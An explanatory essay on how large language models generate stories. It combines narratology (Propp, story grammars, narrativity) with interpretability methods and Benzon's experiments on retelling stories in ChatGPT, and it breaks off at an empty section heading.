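# How a chatbot generates stories, and what it knows about narrative structure

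## How chatbots write, and what makes a text a story

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that replies to typed requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output by arithmetic. Story writing has become one of the most popular uses of large language models, according to *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot asked for a story about a lost boat will usually return something with a character, a problem and an ending, even though it produces the text in small pieces from left to right and nobody has given it an outline.

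To describe what happens in between takes some vocabulary from machine learning and some from narratology, the systematic study of narrative. A four-sentence story is enough to illustrate both:

> Ruth kept a rowing boat on the river. One night a flood carried the boat away. Ruth wanted it back. She walked downstream and found it in the reeds.

### From prompt to text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Boat" is usually a single token, while a rare word may break into several. Software called a tokenizer splits the user's request, or prompt, into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

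The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer and position in the text is called the hidden state. Most current chatbots use a design called the transformer, whose layers contain attention heads and neurons. Attention heads bring information into a position from earlier positions. For example, at "it" in "Ruth wanted it back", a head can use what previous layers computed at the earlier word "boat". Neurons then transform the hidden state at each position separately. Heads and neurons both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input.

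After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose the text so far ends with "a flood carried the boat" and, using invented figures, the candidates at T = 1 are "away" with 80%, "off" with 15% and "downstream" with 5%. At T = 0.5, the same scores give "away" about 96%. At T = 2, they give "away" 59% and "downstream" 15%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the most likely wording even more likely, while raising it gives unusual wordings a better chance.

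The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. It never goes back to change a token. Many chatbots now generate working notes before the reply, which may include an outline of the story, but the same loop produces these notes, one token at a time.

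To avoid repeating calculations, the program stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the network uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. These results follow entirely from the tokens. So unless a developer adds external memory, the program has no plot summary or list of characters beyond the text and what the network computes from it.

At T = 1, the probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

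P(x_1, …, x_n | prompt) = Π_t P(x_t | prompt, x_1, …, x_(t−1))

One can factor any probability distribution over texts from left to right, even one that describes the work of novelists who outline every chapter in advance. So we can't infer from the left-to-right order alone how much of the later story already affects the computation at an early word.

### Pretraining and post-training

The weights get their values through training, most of which is pretraining. In pretraining, the model runs over a very large body of text and, at every position, assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. Its error, the prediction loss, is −log p, which is zero when the model gave the right token a probability of 1 and grows as p falls. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, then repeats this across the whole body of text. If Ruth's story were in that text, one adjustment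 would make "away" a little more probable after "a flood carried the boat". The procedure doesn't require anyone to label a plot, a character or an ending.

Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text, is one example of what models learn from. It holds over 3 trillion tokens, almost all of them English. Johnson and colleagues sample from twelve of its sources, which include web pages, news, encyclopedic text, books and social media. Much of this text is not fiction, and some of it, such as navigation menus and lists of unrelated items, is hardly prose.

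Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it receives in a likely way. Given the line "Write a story about a lost boat", a base model may write the story, or it may add more exercises, since on many web pages such a line is part of a worksheet.

Post-training turns a base model into a chatbot. Developers typically start by training the model on example conversations, in much the same way as in pretraining. People or other models then compare or grade alternative answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the better-rated kind of answer more probable. These are the same weights that pretraining set, and the generation loop doesn't change. The chatbot receives each conversation in a fixed format, as one running text with special markers between the user's messages and its own, often with the developer's instructions at the top.

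Whether an experiment used a base model or a chatbot affects how to interpret its results. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies three base models, GPT-2-Small (about 124 million weights), Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion). Its results cannot come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and they may not hold unchanged for a chatbot many times the size.

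### Events, and the way a text tells them

Narratologists distinguish the events of a story from how they are told. The Russian formalists of the early twentieth century called the events in chronological order the *fabula* and their presentation the *sujet*. French structuralists later used the terms *histoire* and *récit*, and English-speaking scholars used "story" and "discourse". *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of 68 papers, uses "fabula" and "discourse" because computer scientists use "story" and "narrative" interchangeably.

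The sentence "Ruth found her boat in the reeds, where the flood had left it" has nearly the same fabula as the last three sentences of the example, but the discourse presents the events in reverse order. A language model produces tokens in the order of the discourse, so here it would have to write "found" before any word about a flood.

Most theorists start by defining an event as a change of state in a character, between characters or in the world of the story. Hühn distinguishes a broad sense of the word from a narrow one in the handbook entry *Event and Eventfulness*. In the broad sense, an event is any change that a text represents, and readers can identify such changes more or less objectively from the verbs. The narrow sense covers only changes that a character, the narrator or a reader has reason to regard as relevant, unexpected or unusual. In Hühn's example, "Mary stepped onto the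 ship" reports only a change of place unless the context makes it the start of an emigration and a new life. Whether a change is an event in the narrow sense is a matter of interpretation, so careful readers can disagree.

Gerald Prince, one of the theorists Hühn discusses, proposed in 1973 that a minimal story consists of a state, an action, and a final state that is the inverse of the first. "Ruth had a boat; a flood took it; Ruth had no boat" meets this definition. Tzvetan Todorov instead described a movement from an equilibrium through a disturbance to a new equilibrium, which fits the longer version, in which Ruth gets the boat back.

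Counting events in millions of passages requires a stricter rule. Johnson and colleagues define an event as a single, bounded occurrence at a particular time, for which a reader can identify what happened and to whom or what. They exclude hypothetical, negated and future events. In the example, "carried", "walked" and "found" clearly qualify. "Kept" does not, because it describes a standing condition. "Wanted" is harder to classify, since the desire must have begun at some moment but the reader learns only that Ruth had it.

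### Narrativity as a matter of degree

Early narratology mostly treated narrative as a yes-or-no category. Many scholars now speak of narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a narrative. Abbott's *Narrativity* reviews the reasons for this change and borrows an example from Marie-Laure Ryan. Readers will argue over whether James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* is a narrative at all, but most will agree that it has less narrativity than *Little Red Riding Hood*. David Herman likewise reserves the word for how far a text is "more or less prototypically storylike". Abbott also notes that it is hard to place a text on such a scale without interpreting it.

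Researchers who study language models have adopted three dimensions from Herman's work. *Agency* is how prominently distinct characters experience and respond to events. *Event sequencing* is how clearly and coherently a text organises its events in time. *World building* is how far the text creates a place that a reader can imagine and perceive. Liu and colleagues define narrativity as the mean of the three dimensions, each rated from 1 to 5. A rater might give Ruth's story 3 for agency, 4 for event sequencing and 2 for world building, since the river and the reeds are named but not described, so its narrativity would be 3. A more vivid description of the river could raise this score as much as a better plot would, and the score alone would not show which had changed.

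Johnson and colleagues divide the same territory more finely, into eleven dimensions that people or software can rate:

- For agency, they rate how far the text filters events through one character's perspective (focalization), the character's emotions, the character's thoughts, change of state, and conflict.
- For setting, their counterpart to world building, they rate concreteness, anchoring in time, anchoring in place, and sensory detail.
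- For events, they record the order in time and the causal relation between neighbouring events.

They also compute event density, the number of events per token. They list change of state under agency because it concerns changes in a character's condition, whereas Hühn defines an event as a change of state. So "agency" scores from different studies may not measure the same thing.

### Propp's functions and the story grammars

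Ratings describe how much narrative a text contains, but not how its parts fit together, which an older line of work studied. In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp broke Russian fairy tales down into 31 functions, such as "the hero leaves home" and "the villain is defeated". A function is a type of action defined by its part in the plot, not by who performs it. For example, a dragon that carries off a princess and a sorcerer who steals a horse both supply the harm that starts the tale. A tale may omit many functions, but Propp held that the ones it includes come in a fixed order. Ruth's story has a loss, a departure and a recovery, but almost none of the other functions.

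A list of this kind is easy to turn into a program. The linguist Joseph Grimes did this in about 1960, according to a survey by Liu, Joshi and Dawson. His system picked some of Propp's functions at random, put them in their proper sequence and filled in prewritten templates to produce simple prose in English or Spanish. A tale from this system has a departure before a victory because the stored sequence puts them in that order. Engineers don't write a sequence like this into a language model.

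In the 1970s psychologists replaced the list with a grammar. Just as a grammar of English divides a sentence into a subject and a predicate, and these into smaller phrases, a story grammar divides a story into parts and the parts into smaller ones. In *Notes on a schema for stories*, Rumelhart (1975) presented a simple story grammar, showed how to use it to find the structure of simple stories, and added preliminary rules for summarising them. In *Remembrance of things parsed*, Mandler and Johnson (1977) argued that people form a schema, a general outline of how stories go, which guides what they take in from a story and what they later recall. They tested their analysis empirically.

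Rumelhart's grammar has eleven rules, which Lang and Goldman (1992), in *Toward a Knowledge Representation for Simple Narratives*, reproduce in full. Most of them pair a division into parts with a relation of meaning that must hold between the parts. Ten of the eleven suffice for Ruth's story:

| Category | Its parts | Relation between the parts | In Ruth's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | setting + episode | the setting allows the episode | the whole text |
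| Setting | any number of states | and | "Ruth kept a rowing boat on the river." |
| Episode | event + reaction | the event initiates the reaction | sentences two to four |
| Event | a change of state, an action, a whole episode, or two events | one event causes or allows the other | "One night a flood carried the boat away." |
| Reaction | internal response + overt response | the internal response motivates the overt one | sentences three and four |
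| Internal response | an emotion or a desire | none | "Ruth wanted it back." |
| Overt response | an action, or a series of attempts | then | "She walked downstream and found it in the reeds." |
| Attempt | plan + application | the plan motivates the application | an unstated plan to search downstream, then the search |
| Application | optional preactions + action + consequence | preactions allow the rest; the action causes, initiates or allows the consequence | "walked downstream" + "found it in the reeds" |
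| Consequence | a reaction or an event | none | Ruth finds the boat |

The remaining rule covers preactions, which are preparatory steps with their own goals. If Ruth had needed to borrow a lantern before she set out, borrowing it would be a preaction.

Some of the categories contain each other. An event can be a whole episode, and a consequence can be a new reaction, so ten or eleven rules can describe stories of any length. If the boat turned out to have a hole in it, Ruth's discovery could lead to another desire and another attempt, and the grammar would need no new rules.

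The parse also depends on what the reader adds. The grammar requires a plan, and although no sentence mentions one, most people would readily say that Ruth went downstream because floods carry things that way. The flood itself fits two categories. Rumelhart described an action as something that an animate being or a natural force does, so the flood is an action, but the loss of the boat is also a change of state. Lang and Goldman, who wanted to rewrite the grammar in formal logic, noticed that his descriptions allow such overlaps. They separated the categories by restricting actions to animate agents, which makes the flood a change of state.

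Interest in story grammars soon faded, partly because John Black and Robert Wilensky attacked them in 1979. They argued that stories require the least restricted class of formal grammar, whereas most of the proposed grammars used context-free rules, which divide a category in the same ways wherever it occurs. They also argued that a story has a point, which gives the reader a reason to care, and that no arrangement of parts supplies it. This text illustrates the problem: "Ruth kept a pencil on her desk. It rolled off. Ruth wanted it back. She bent down and picked it up." The grammar gives it almost the same parse as the story of the boat, although the fall of a pencil is an event only in Hühn's broad sense.

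Lang and Goldman concede that the rules exclude too little and that the relations between the parts are vague. But they reply that a theory of points leaves the regular structure of stories unexplained, and that Black and Wilensky did not consider the experiments on recall. They add that the two sides had different texts in mind, since simple folk tales often lack an opponent with his or her own goals. The critics seem right that such a grammar does not distinguish good stories from dull ones, but it can still describe precisely what it means for an ending to resolve an earlier problem.

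### Probes, features, ablation and steering

Everything so far applies to finished texts. If a model's weights are available, researchers can also record and alter its hidden states while it processes a text. Four techniques are common in this work.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from hidden states. To detect incoherence, the researcher might collect many stories like Ruth's, along with spoiled copies in which Ruth finds the boat before she has lost it. The researcher would then record the hidden state h at the end of each story and fit a formula such as p = σ(w·h + b) to tell the two kinds apart, where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the formula also sorts new stories correctly, the hidden states carry information about coherence, whether or not the model uses it.

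**Sparse autoencoder feature.** A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each hidden state h as a constant vector b plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a set of thousands: h ≈ b + Σ a_i d_i, where most of the weights a_i are zero. Each direction d_i is a feature, and a_i measures how active it is at a given token. One feature might be active at "wanted" in Ruth's story and at mentions of wishes elsewhere. A researcher would label it accordingly or use an automatically generated label from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features.

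**Ablation.** Ablating part of a network means switching it off, for instance by setting a group of features to zero, to see what changes. A researcher could ablate the features that respond to desire, run Ruth's story through the model again and measure how much the prediction loss rises at "walked downstream". Liu and colleagues also ablate ten random sets of the same size for comparison, because a rise in loss means little if ablating random features raises it just as much.

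**Steering** adds a chosen direction v to the hidden states during generation, so h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction can be a single feature, or the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of texts, such as stories about frightened characters and stories about calm ones. A researcher could prompt the model with the first three sentences about Ruth, add the direction for fear, and see whether she still goes downstream in the continuation or stays indoors.

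## What an explanation of story generation must account for

Every sentence in the following passage is grammatical, and each takes up something from the one before it:

> Ruth kept a rowing boat on the river. The river turned the wheel of a mill. The mill belonged to a baker in the next town. The town grew excellent plums.

Few readers would call this a story. If we could explain how a chatbot gets its grammar right and links each sentence to the last, we would have explained this passage completely, but not the story of the flood. At least six things would still need an explanation:

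- *A later part resolves an early problem.* The flood takes the boat in the second sentence, and Ruth recovers it in the fourth. If forty sentences about a market day and a quarrel came in between, the loss would still need an outcome.
- *Characters act for reasons.* Ruth walks downstream because she wants the boat and floods carry things that way. If she walked upstream, the sentence would be just as grammatical, but a reader would wonder why.
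- *Facts persist until something changes them.* If Ruth burns her only oars for warmth on Monday, she can't row home on Tuesday. Repeating earlier facts isn't enough either, since the boat is at its mooring before the flood and in the reeds after it.
- *Events cause one another.* "A flood carried the boat away, and Ruth's cousin got married" reports two events in order, but neither brings about the other. In the original story, there would be no search without the flood.
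- *The story ends at a suitable point.* After the reeds, the text could go on to Ruth's supper, her washing-up and her night's sleep without contradicting anything. For a language model, stopping is one more prediction, since the end marker is a token like any other.
- *One change of premise alters many later details.* If Ruth keeps a pig instead of a boat, she will probably call its name and follow its tracks, and she may find it eating a neighbour's apples. The loss, the search and the recovery stay the same.

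Rumelhart's grammar covers part of this list, since its relations "initiates" and "motivates" describe causes and reasons. But it has no rule that prevents Ruth from rowing with burnt oars. The effect of a changed premise isn't visible in any single story, so a researcher has to compare two. A good explanation would also cover failures. If we know how a model keeps track of the oars, we should be able to predict when it will lose track of them.

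### Next-word prediction and the chain rule

Predicting one word at a time doesn't rule out any of this, although people often object that it does. The chain rule, P(w_1 … w_n) = Π_i P(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1)), factors the probability of a careful planner's stories from left to right in the same way.

A hypothetical novelist writes many versions of Ruth's story and always decides on the ending first. In half of them Ruth finds the boat, and in the other half it is gone for good. The novelist uses the opening to prepare the reader for the ending. When Ruth will find the boat, the novelist describes the river as "slow" in 90% of openings and "fast" in 10%. When she won't, the river is "slow" in 30% and "fast" in 70%.

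A program that only draws the next word, without ever deciding on an ending, can produce the same stories as the novelist in the same proportions. It must write "slow" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. Ruth finds the boat in 0.45 / 0.60 = 75% of the novelist's stories with a slow river, so when the program reaches the search in such a story, it writes "found" with probability 75%. After "fast", the probability is 0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5%. The program therefore produces a slow river and a recovered boat in 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of its stories, as often as the novelist does (0.5 × 0.9). The other three combinations match as well, so even with unlimited stories, nobody could tell from the texts which writer had decided on the ending in advance.

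In general, if k stands for the planner's hidden plan, the matching next-word probability is an average over the plans that fit the text so far:

P(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1)) = Σ_k P(k | w_1 … w_(i−1)) × P(w_i | k, w_1 … w_(i−1))

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contains a similar result for energy-based models, which score a complete sequence instead of building it step by step. A sequence's probability under these models also factors exactly into next-token probabilities, and computing each one requires a sum over all possible continuations. Accurate next-token probabilities therefore depend on how texts tend to continue and end. A network might approximate this dependence by representing possible endings, or it might have learned only that slow rivers go with recovered boats. We therefore also can't conclude that a chatbot must have a plan because its stories look planned.

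A model that generates one word at a time may still have been trained with rewards for whole texts. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) mentions the possibility of distilling a model that scores whole texts into one that writes from left to right, so that quick next-token choices reproduce the results of a slower evaluation. Chatbot post-training is partly similar, since graders judge complete answers and the adjusted weights then affect every token.

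The chain rule guarantees that the right next-word probabilities exist, but not that a network can compute them. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an extreme example, a document that states a large number and then its two prime factors. A writer who is free to work in any order can easily pick two primes, multiply them and put the product first. A program that must write the product before predicting the factors has to factorise the number. If factorising is as hard as most experts believe, no efficient left-to-right model can come close to the right distribution over such documents.

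A detective story has a little of this structure, because an author can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues. But many culprits will fit a given set of clues, whereas a product of two primes has only one factorisation, so finding a culprit who fits is much easier than factoring the product. A chatbot also doesn't have to work out the story in reading order. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to factor a distribution over texts, and a chatbot that names the culprit in its working notes has in effect written the ending first.

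Training may also fail to find probabilities that a network could compute. In ordinary training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token after the real preceding text, never after its own earlier output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a minimal planning task on which teacher forcing failed to produce an accurate next-token predictor, even though the task is straightforward to learn. This happened with both the transformer and Mamba, a different network design. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training a model to predict several tokens in advance can solve the problem. So "only predicts the next word" correctly describes the form of the output, but we have to study a particular model to learn how good its predictions are and what the network computes to make them.

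### TALE-SPIN, a program with readable rules

For some programs, we can answer such questions by reading the rules. James Meehan, a doctoral student at Yale, wrote TALE-SPIN in the mid-1970s to tell stories about talking animals with problems such as hunger or thirst. His dissertation, *The Metanovel*, lists things such a program needs, including knowledge about planning, how kinds of goals relate to each other, and how to express a story in natural language. Meehan wrote this knowledge into the program as explicit procedures.

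Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.2*, follows one of the program's stories step by step. The user chooses a bear, Arthur, and makes him hungry. The program adds to its memory that Arthur knows he is hungry, and an inference rule turns this into a goal. The procedure for hunger checks whether Arthur knows of any honey or berries. He doesn't, so it picks honey at random as the food to look for. To get honey, he must learn where some is, which means asking a friend. He believes that George Bird likes him, but he must be near George to ask him, so he walks to George's tree. A reader can explain the walk by tracing this chain of goals back to Arthur's hunger.

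George then lies about the honey. TALE-SPIN can handle this because it stores every fact together with who believes it, so Arthur can believe in honey that doesn't exist in the story world. According to *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (Dehn, 1981), the program also respects physical causality, so a worm ceases to exist once a bird has eaten it.

The program's failures are just as traceable. In one story Joe Bear asks Irving Bird where to find honey and offers him a worm in return. Joe doesn't know where any worms are, so he asks Irving, who refuses to tell him. Joe then offers him a worm for that information too, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Meehan fixed this by recording each character's failed goals and checking whether a character already had a goal before adding it again. In another story Henry Ant drowns beside his friend Bill Bird, because characters learned of each other's presence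 only through speech and Henry couldn't call for help. Meehan added a rule that characters notice who is nearby, and Bill then saved Henry.

One version ended with "Gravity drowned." Meehan had represented falling as an act in which gravity, as a character, grasps Henry and moves both of them into the river. Gravity drowned because, unlike Henry, it had no friend to pull it out. After Meehan changed the rule so that gravity pushed Henry instead, gravity no longer fell in.

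TALE-SPIN's rules were readable, but its behavior was still hard to predict. In a recollection that Wardrip-Fruin published in *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (2006), Meehan said he enjoyed adding rules because he couldn't foresee how they would interact. The rules also didn't cover everything on the list at the start of this section. Arthur's story ends with him still hungry, because neither animal knew of any food for a bear and all his plans were bound to fail. A commenter on the 2006 post argued that characters who merely pursue their own goals rarely produce a story, and that the result is a record of problem-solving without an overall shape. Meehan knew that planning alone wasn't enough. He said that a hungry bear eating the honey right next to him is not a story, and he had the program put obstacles in the way. The program handled causes, reasons and persistent facts well, but it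 largely lacked an author's sense of the whole story.

TALE-SPIN had written rules for how characters behave, but a chatbot's weights don't contain rules that a developer can read. If one of its characters drowns beside an inattentive friend, the developer can't look up a missing rule about noticing who is nearby. TALE-SPIN also worked out a story's events in a formal notation first, and a separate program called Mumble then put them into English. Meehan translated the failed stories by hand, which is why they read so well. A language model uses the same tokens to determine both the events and the wording.

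### Benzon's three levels

Because nobody wrote the rules a chatbot follows, we have to decide what kind of description would explain its stories. William Benzon (2023), in *What would it mean to understand how a large language model works?*, distinguishes three levels. The *phenomenal* level is observable behaviour, here the changes ChatGPT makes when it retells a story with a different hero. The *engine* is the transformer and its arithmetic. The *matrix* lies between them and is the organisation that shapes the next-token probabilities. Benzon conjectures that these probabilities follow a hierarchy of three nested layers (the whole story, the segments within it and the sentences within each segment) and that the weights encode this hierarchy. On this view, the probability of "found" in Ruth's story depends on the grammar of the sentence, on the fact that she is searching and on where a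 search falls in a story of loss and recovery.

Benzon has also argued that one can't understand a story grammar by studying neurons, real or artificial, any more than one can understand a word processor by studying its assembly language, a notation for a computer's basic instructions. He thinks there would be far too much detail to read even if every number in the network became transparent. He later replaced "story grammar" with "story trajectory", meaning a path through the space of a model's internal states, because "grammar" suggests rules that a designer imposed from above.

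His claim is plausible where it concerns vocabulary. A complete record of a network's activity at "found" would be a long list of numbers, without the words "loss" or "recovery". Someone has to supply those terms. The same is true of TALE-SPIN, where a listing of the machine's basic instructions would be a poor way to learn that Arthur wants honey.

But a word processor's programmers wrote its higher-level description first, so we know which description is correct. No one wrote the middle level of a language model, so rival accounts of it can fit the same stories. Suppose Ruth nearly always finds her boat in a model's stories. One account is that the network represents an unsolved problem and raises the probability of words that solve it. Another is that the network detects the tone of a children's story, in which most things end well.

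Experiments on parts of the network can help choose between the two accounts. A researcher could look for features that become active when the boat disappears and inactive when Ruth finds it, ablate them, and measure the prediction loss at each sentence. If the first account is right, the loss should rise mainly where a problem is solved. If the second is right, such features may not exist, or ablating them may affect cheerful wording throughout the text.

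Liu and colleagues did something similar for the broader notion of narrativity. Ablating sets of components whose activity rose with narrativity increased the prediction loss more for strongly narrative texts in eight of nine comparisons. Ablating random sets of the same size did not have this effect. For Herman's three dimensions, a higher-level description from narratology, they found some separate effects for agency and event sequencing but none for world building. A unit-level experiment thus supported two parts of a higher-level description but not the third.

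The study didn't test Benzon's conjecture about nested segments, so it doesn't refute it. The sets also often contained thousands of neurons or features, and the causal claims apply to each set as a whole. But the study does show that the two levels can constrain each other. Benzon seems to allow for this, since he expects experiments on behaviour to suggest what to look for inside the network. So his claim holds in a weaker form: studying neurons alone won't reveal what a story is, but experiments on them can help show whether a given description of story structure fits the model.

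### Grades of evidence

People who say that a model "knows" something about stories may have very different evidence in mind. For example, there are six grades of evidence for the claim that a model knows, after the second sentence, that Ruth's boat is missing. The tests for the later grades are mostly more demanding, though a model can pass a later test and fail an earlier one.

The simplest is that *the output shows it*. Ruth goes looking for the boat and doesn't row it across the river before she finds it. This consistency is evidence of a reliable ability if it also appears with unfamiliar objects and over long stretches of text. It doesn't establish what produces the behaviour, since the model may have learned a stock sequence of flood, search and discovery. The example of the novelist shows that even a perfect match between texts can settle little about what produced them.

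Next, *a researcher can decode it*, using a probe that reads from the hidden states whether the boat is missing or in its place. The probe may have picked up something simpler, such as the word "flood", so the test stories should include floods that leave the boat at its mooring. Even if the probe passes this test, the model may not use the information. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for future events, where decodable information may reflect anticipation or may only be useful for the current prediction.

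A stricter test is to train a second predictor on only the text up to the same point and check whether decoding from hidden states beats it. Jung and colleagues used hidden states to predict the types of at least four upcoming events better than they could from how common each type was, but they clearly beat both of their main text-only predictors only for the next event. Much of what a probe finds may therefore be available to anyone who reads the text.

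Such an advantage for the hidden states means that the network has put information from the text into a form that a simple classifier can use, or that the text-only predictor was too weak. A stronger text-only predictor might close the gap. With the weights fixed, the hidden state h is a function of the text so far, including the prompt, so it can't hold more information about a future event y than that text does. Formally, I(h; y) ≤ I(text; y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

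*Altering it changes the story* is the first grade that concerns causes. If a researcher steers the hidden states towards "the boat is back" and Ruth no longer goes looking for it, the steering has changed the plot. Good decoding doesn't guarantee this effect. Jung and colleagues probed four chatbots and could predict coming events best from Gemma, but steering Gemma didn't give the intended control. Steering OLMo did, at higher strengths. Even when steering works, the model may not normally use the steered direction, because a strong push can move hidden states to values they would never reach on their own.

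It also matters whether *the change is selective*. After the intervention, Ruth should stop searching but still have the same name, live by the same river and speak in grammatical sentences, and a random intervention of equal size shouldn't have the same effect. Liu and colleagues tested selectivity on whole tasks. Ablating narrative features harmed story completion more than random ablation did, without comparable harm to performance on elementary science questions. A selective effect doesn't show what the altered parts respond to. Narrative texts tend to contain more personal names and past-tense verbs than other texts, so ablating features for names and tense might produce a similar pattern.

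The most demanding grade is that *the model can use it in new tasks and report it*. Besides continuing the story, the model could say what Ruth has lost, choose the better of two endings or rewrite the story so that the boat never turns up. This flexibility would be evidence that the model isn't just following a stock sequence. But a correct report may come from a different source than the story itself. Benzon found that ChatGPT could define a story quite well, but he doubted that it used the definition when telling one, because a model can assemble a definition from the many accounts of stories on the web. To show that the report and the story share a source, a researcher would have to alter one internal state and find that the story and the model's answers about it change together. Even then, it would remain an open question whether the model has a concept of story.

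## What changes when one character is replaced

In January 2023, William Benzon compared two stories ChatGPT wrote for the same prompt, "Tell me a story about a hero". In one, a male hero takes up a sword and shield and kills a dragon. In the other, a princess named Aurora calms a dragon by singing to it. Benzon argued in *The structuralist aesthetics of ChatGPT* (2023) that the details of each story belong together, so having Aurora kill her dragon with a knife would not have fit her story.

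The comparison reminded him of the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, whose four-volume *Mythologiques* begins with one myth, sets a slightly different one beside it and describes the difference as a transformation. Lévi-Strauss compared hundreds of myths this way. According to *Computable Structuralism* (2026), he considered two myths comparable if permitted substitutions and inversions turn one into the other, whether or not they share motifs. For example, a tale about a boy who climbs a tree to steal fire could be turned into one about a girl who dives into a lake to return water. *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (2025) gives the example of the coyote of Native American myth, whose role became one that other tricksters could fill.

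Lévi-Strauss had to infer his transformations from existing myths, but Benzon could produce them by giving ChatGPT a story and asking for the same story with one character changed. He then noted what else changed. His working paper *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering* (2023) contains twelve such experiments. Most replace the hero, but the last four keep a hero called William the Lazy and change his enemy, in one case to clowns who kill by laughter.

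### William the Lazy and XP-708-DQ

The source story is about Aurora and has five paragraphs of three sentences each. In one experiment, Benzon asked ChatGPT to retell "the same story" with prince William the Lazy in Aurora's place, keeping the basic story but making other changes if necessary. In another, he asked for "a similar story about XP-708-DQ" without saying who or what XP-708-DQ was.

Benzon divides hero stories of this kind into five segments. *Donné*, French for "given", is the opening situation. *Disturb* introduces a danger, *Plan* and *Execute* deal with it, and *Celebrate* closes the story. He defines the segments by their relations to one another, so almost any event can serve as *Disturb* if it threatens the opening situation. He stresses that the names are an analyst's labels and don't refer to modules in the network.

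| Segment | Source: Aurora | William the Lazy | XP-708-DQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donné | A kind princess has golden hair and a beautiful singing voice. | A kind prince has sandy hair, a quick wit and a reputation for laziness. | A robot has a silver body, red eyes and a gift for solving problems. |
| Disturb | A dragon terrorises the kingdom, and the knights and soldiers can't defeat it. | The same, word for word. | A witch casts a spell on the kingdom, and the knights and soldiers can't stop her. |
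| Plan | Aurora sets out to save her people and travels for days through snow to the dragon's lair. | William wants to save his people but not to leave his castle, so he thinks until he finds an easy way. | The robot sets out to save the kingdom and travels for days through mountains and forests to the witch's lair. |
| Execute | She sings until the dragon is calm. | He gives the knights a potion against the dragon's flames, and they defeat it while he advises from the castle. | It defeats the witch in battle with its technology and tactics. |
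| Celebrate | The people cheer, and she lives happily ever after. | The people cheer, he lives happily ever after, and the narrator adds that a little laziness can have its advantages. | The people cheer, and it lives happily ever after. |

In William's story, most of the changes follow from his laziness. A lazy man won't trek through the snow, so someone else has to fight the dragon. But the story has already established that the knights can't beat it, and the potion solves this problem. Changing the hero thus leads to a new incident three paragraphs later, and that incident is also consistent with a fact the change didn't affect. Of the results described here, this is the hardest to explain as mere word replacement.

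XP-708-DQ's story keeps the journey and the celebration almost sentence by sentence, but it replaces the dragon with a witch, and it isn't obvious why a robot hero would lead to that change. The witch was only one of several outcomes, since when Benzon ran the substitution again, the story moved to a galaxy "far, far away" that aliens attacked in spaceships. The enemy also varied between runs when he turned Aurora into a giant chocolate milkshake. It was a heatwave in one run, an erupting volcano in another and a monster that ruined everyone's mood in a third. The heatwave version also replaced the knights and soldiers with ice cream and cakes, which could not withstand the heat.

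### The nested conjecture

Benzon explains these patterns by conjecturing that next-token probabilities are nested by story, segment and sentence, and that each level narrows the possibilities the level above leaves open. In *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word*, he adds that the whole trajectory is in place when the story begins, as a loose plan that doesn't fix particular sentences.

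One can write the nesting as an equation. Let k stand for choices that hold throughout a story, such as its hero and its kind of world, and s for the current segment:

P(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1)) = Σ_k Σ_s P(k | w_1 … w_(i−1)) × P(s | k, w_1 … w_(i−1)) × P(w_i | k, s, w_1 … w_(i−1))

In the heatwave story, k includes a world of desserts. When s is Disturb and the text reaches the helpless defenders, "ice cream" becomes more probable than "knights".

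The equation holds for any source of text and any way of sorting stories and segments, so it implies nothing specific about ChatGPT. A testable conjecture requires further assumptions, for example that k stays nearly constant through a story, that s moves through the segments in order, and that the exact wording of earlier segments matters little once k and s are known. Under these assumptions, a new hero should affect every segment, while a change to an incidental detail should mostly affect the segment it appears in. The segments should keep their order in both cases.

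Benzon also says that, roughly, the more the new character differs from the old one, the more the story changes. For example, Prince Henry the Eloquent resembles Aurora except that he is a good talker, and his story differs from hers mainly in his looks and in how he talks to the dragon instead of singing. The milkshake story, with its desserts and heatwave, changes much more.

The size of the William substitution is harder to judge. A lazy prince is presumably closer to a princess than a robot is, yet his story departs further from the source's plot. XP-708-DQ's story changes more of the characters and scenery but mostly keeps the plot. So a "large" substitution could mean a very different kind of being, or a character who can't do what the plot requires. If the analyst picks the meaning after reading the results, the prediction can hardly fail. The prompts also differed, and a request for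 "a similar story" leaves more room for a new villain than a request for "the same story".

### How much the model could copy

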